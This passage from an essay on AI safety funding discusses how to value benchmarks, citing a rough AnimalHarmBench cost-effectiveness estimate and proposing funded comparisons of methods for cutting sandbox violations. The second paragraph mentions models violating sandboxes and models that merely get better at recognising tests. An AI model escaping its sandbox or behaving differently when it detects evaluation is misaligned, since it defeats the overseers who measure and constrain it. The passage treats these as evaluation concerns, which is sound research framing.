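One existing model does estimate the value of a test as a project. In *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, Michael Dickens describes a rough comparison of how well AnimalHarmBench and conventional animal advocacy would improve a superintelligent AI's treatment of animals. He calls the inputs "extremely made-up". Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. That correction would make the benchmark look ten times as cost-effective, but nobody could correct its assumed effect on a future superintelligence in the same way.

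Test results are better suited to comparing safety methods with each other. A funder could give two teams $1 million each to reduce sandbox violations in copies of the same model. If one team cut the violation rate from 10% to 5% and the other cut it to 8%, the first would have achieved more for the money on that test. The funder would need to use scenarios that neither team had seen and check that neither model had simply become better at recognising tests.
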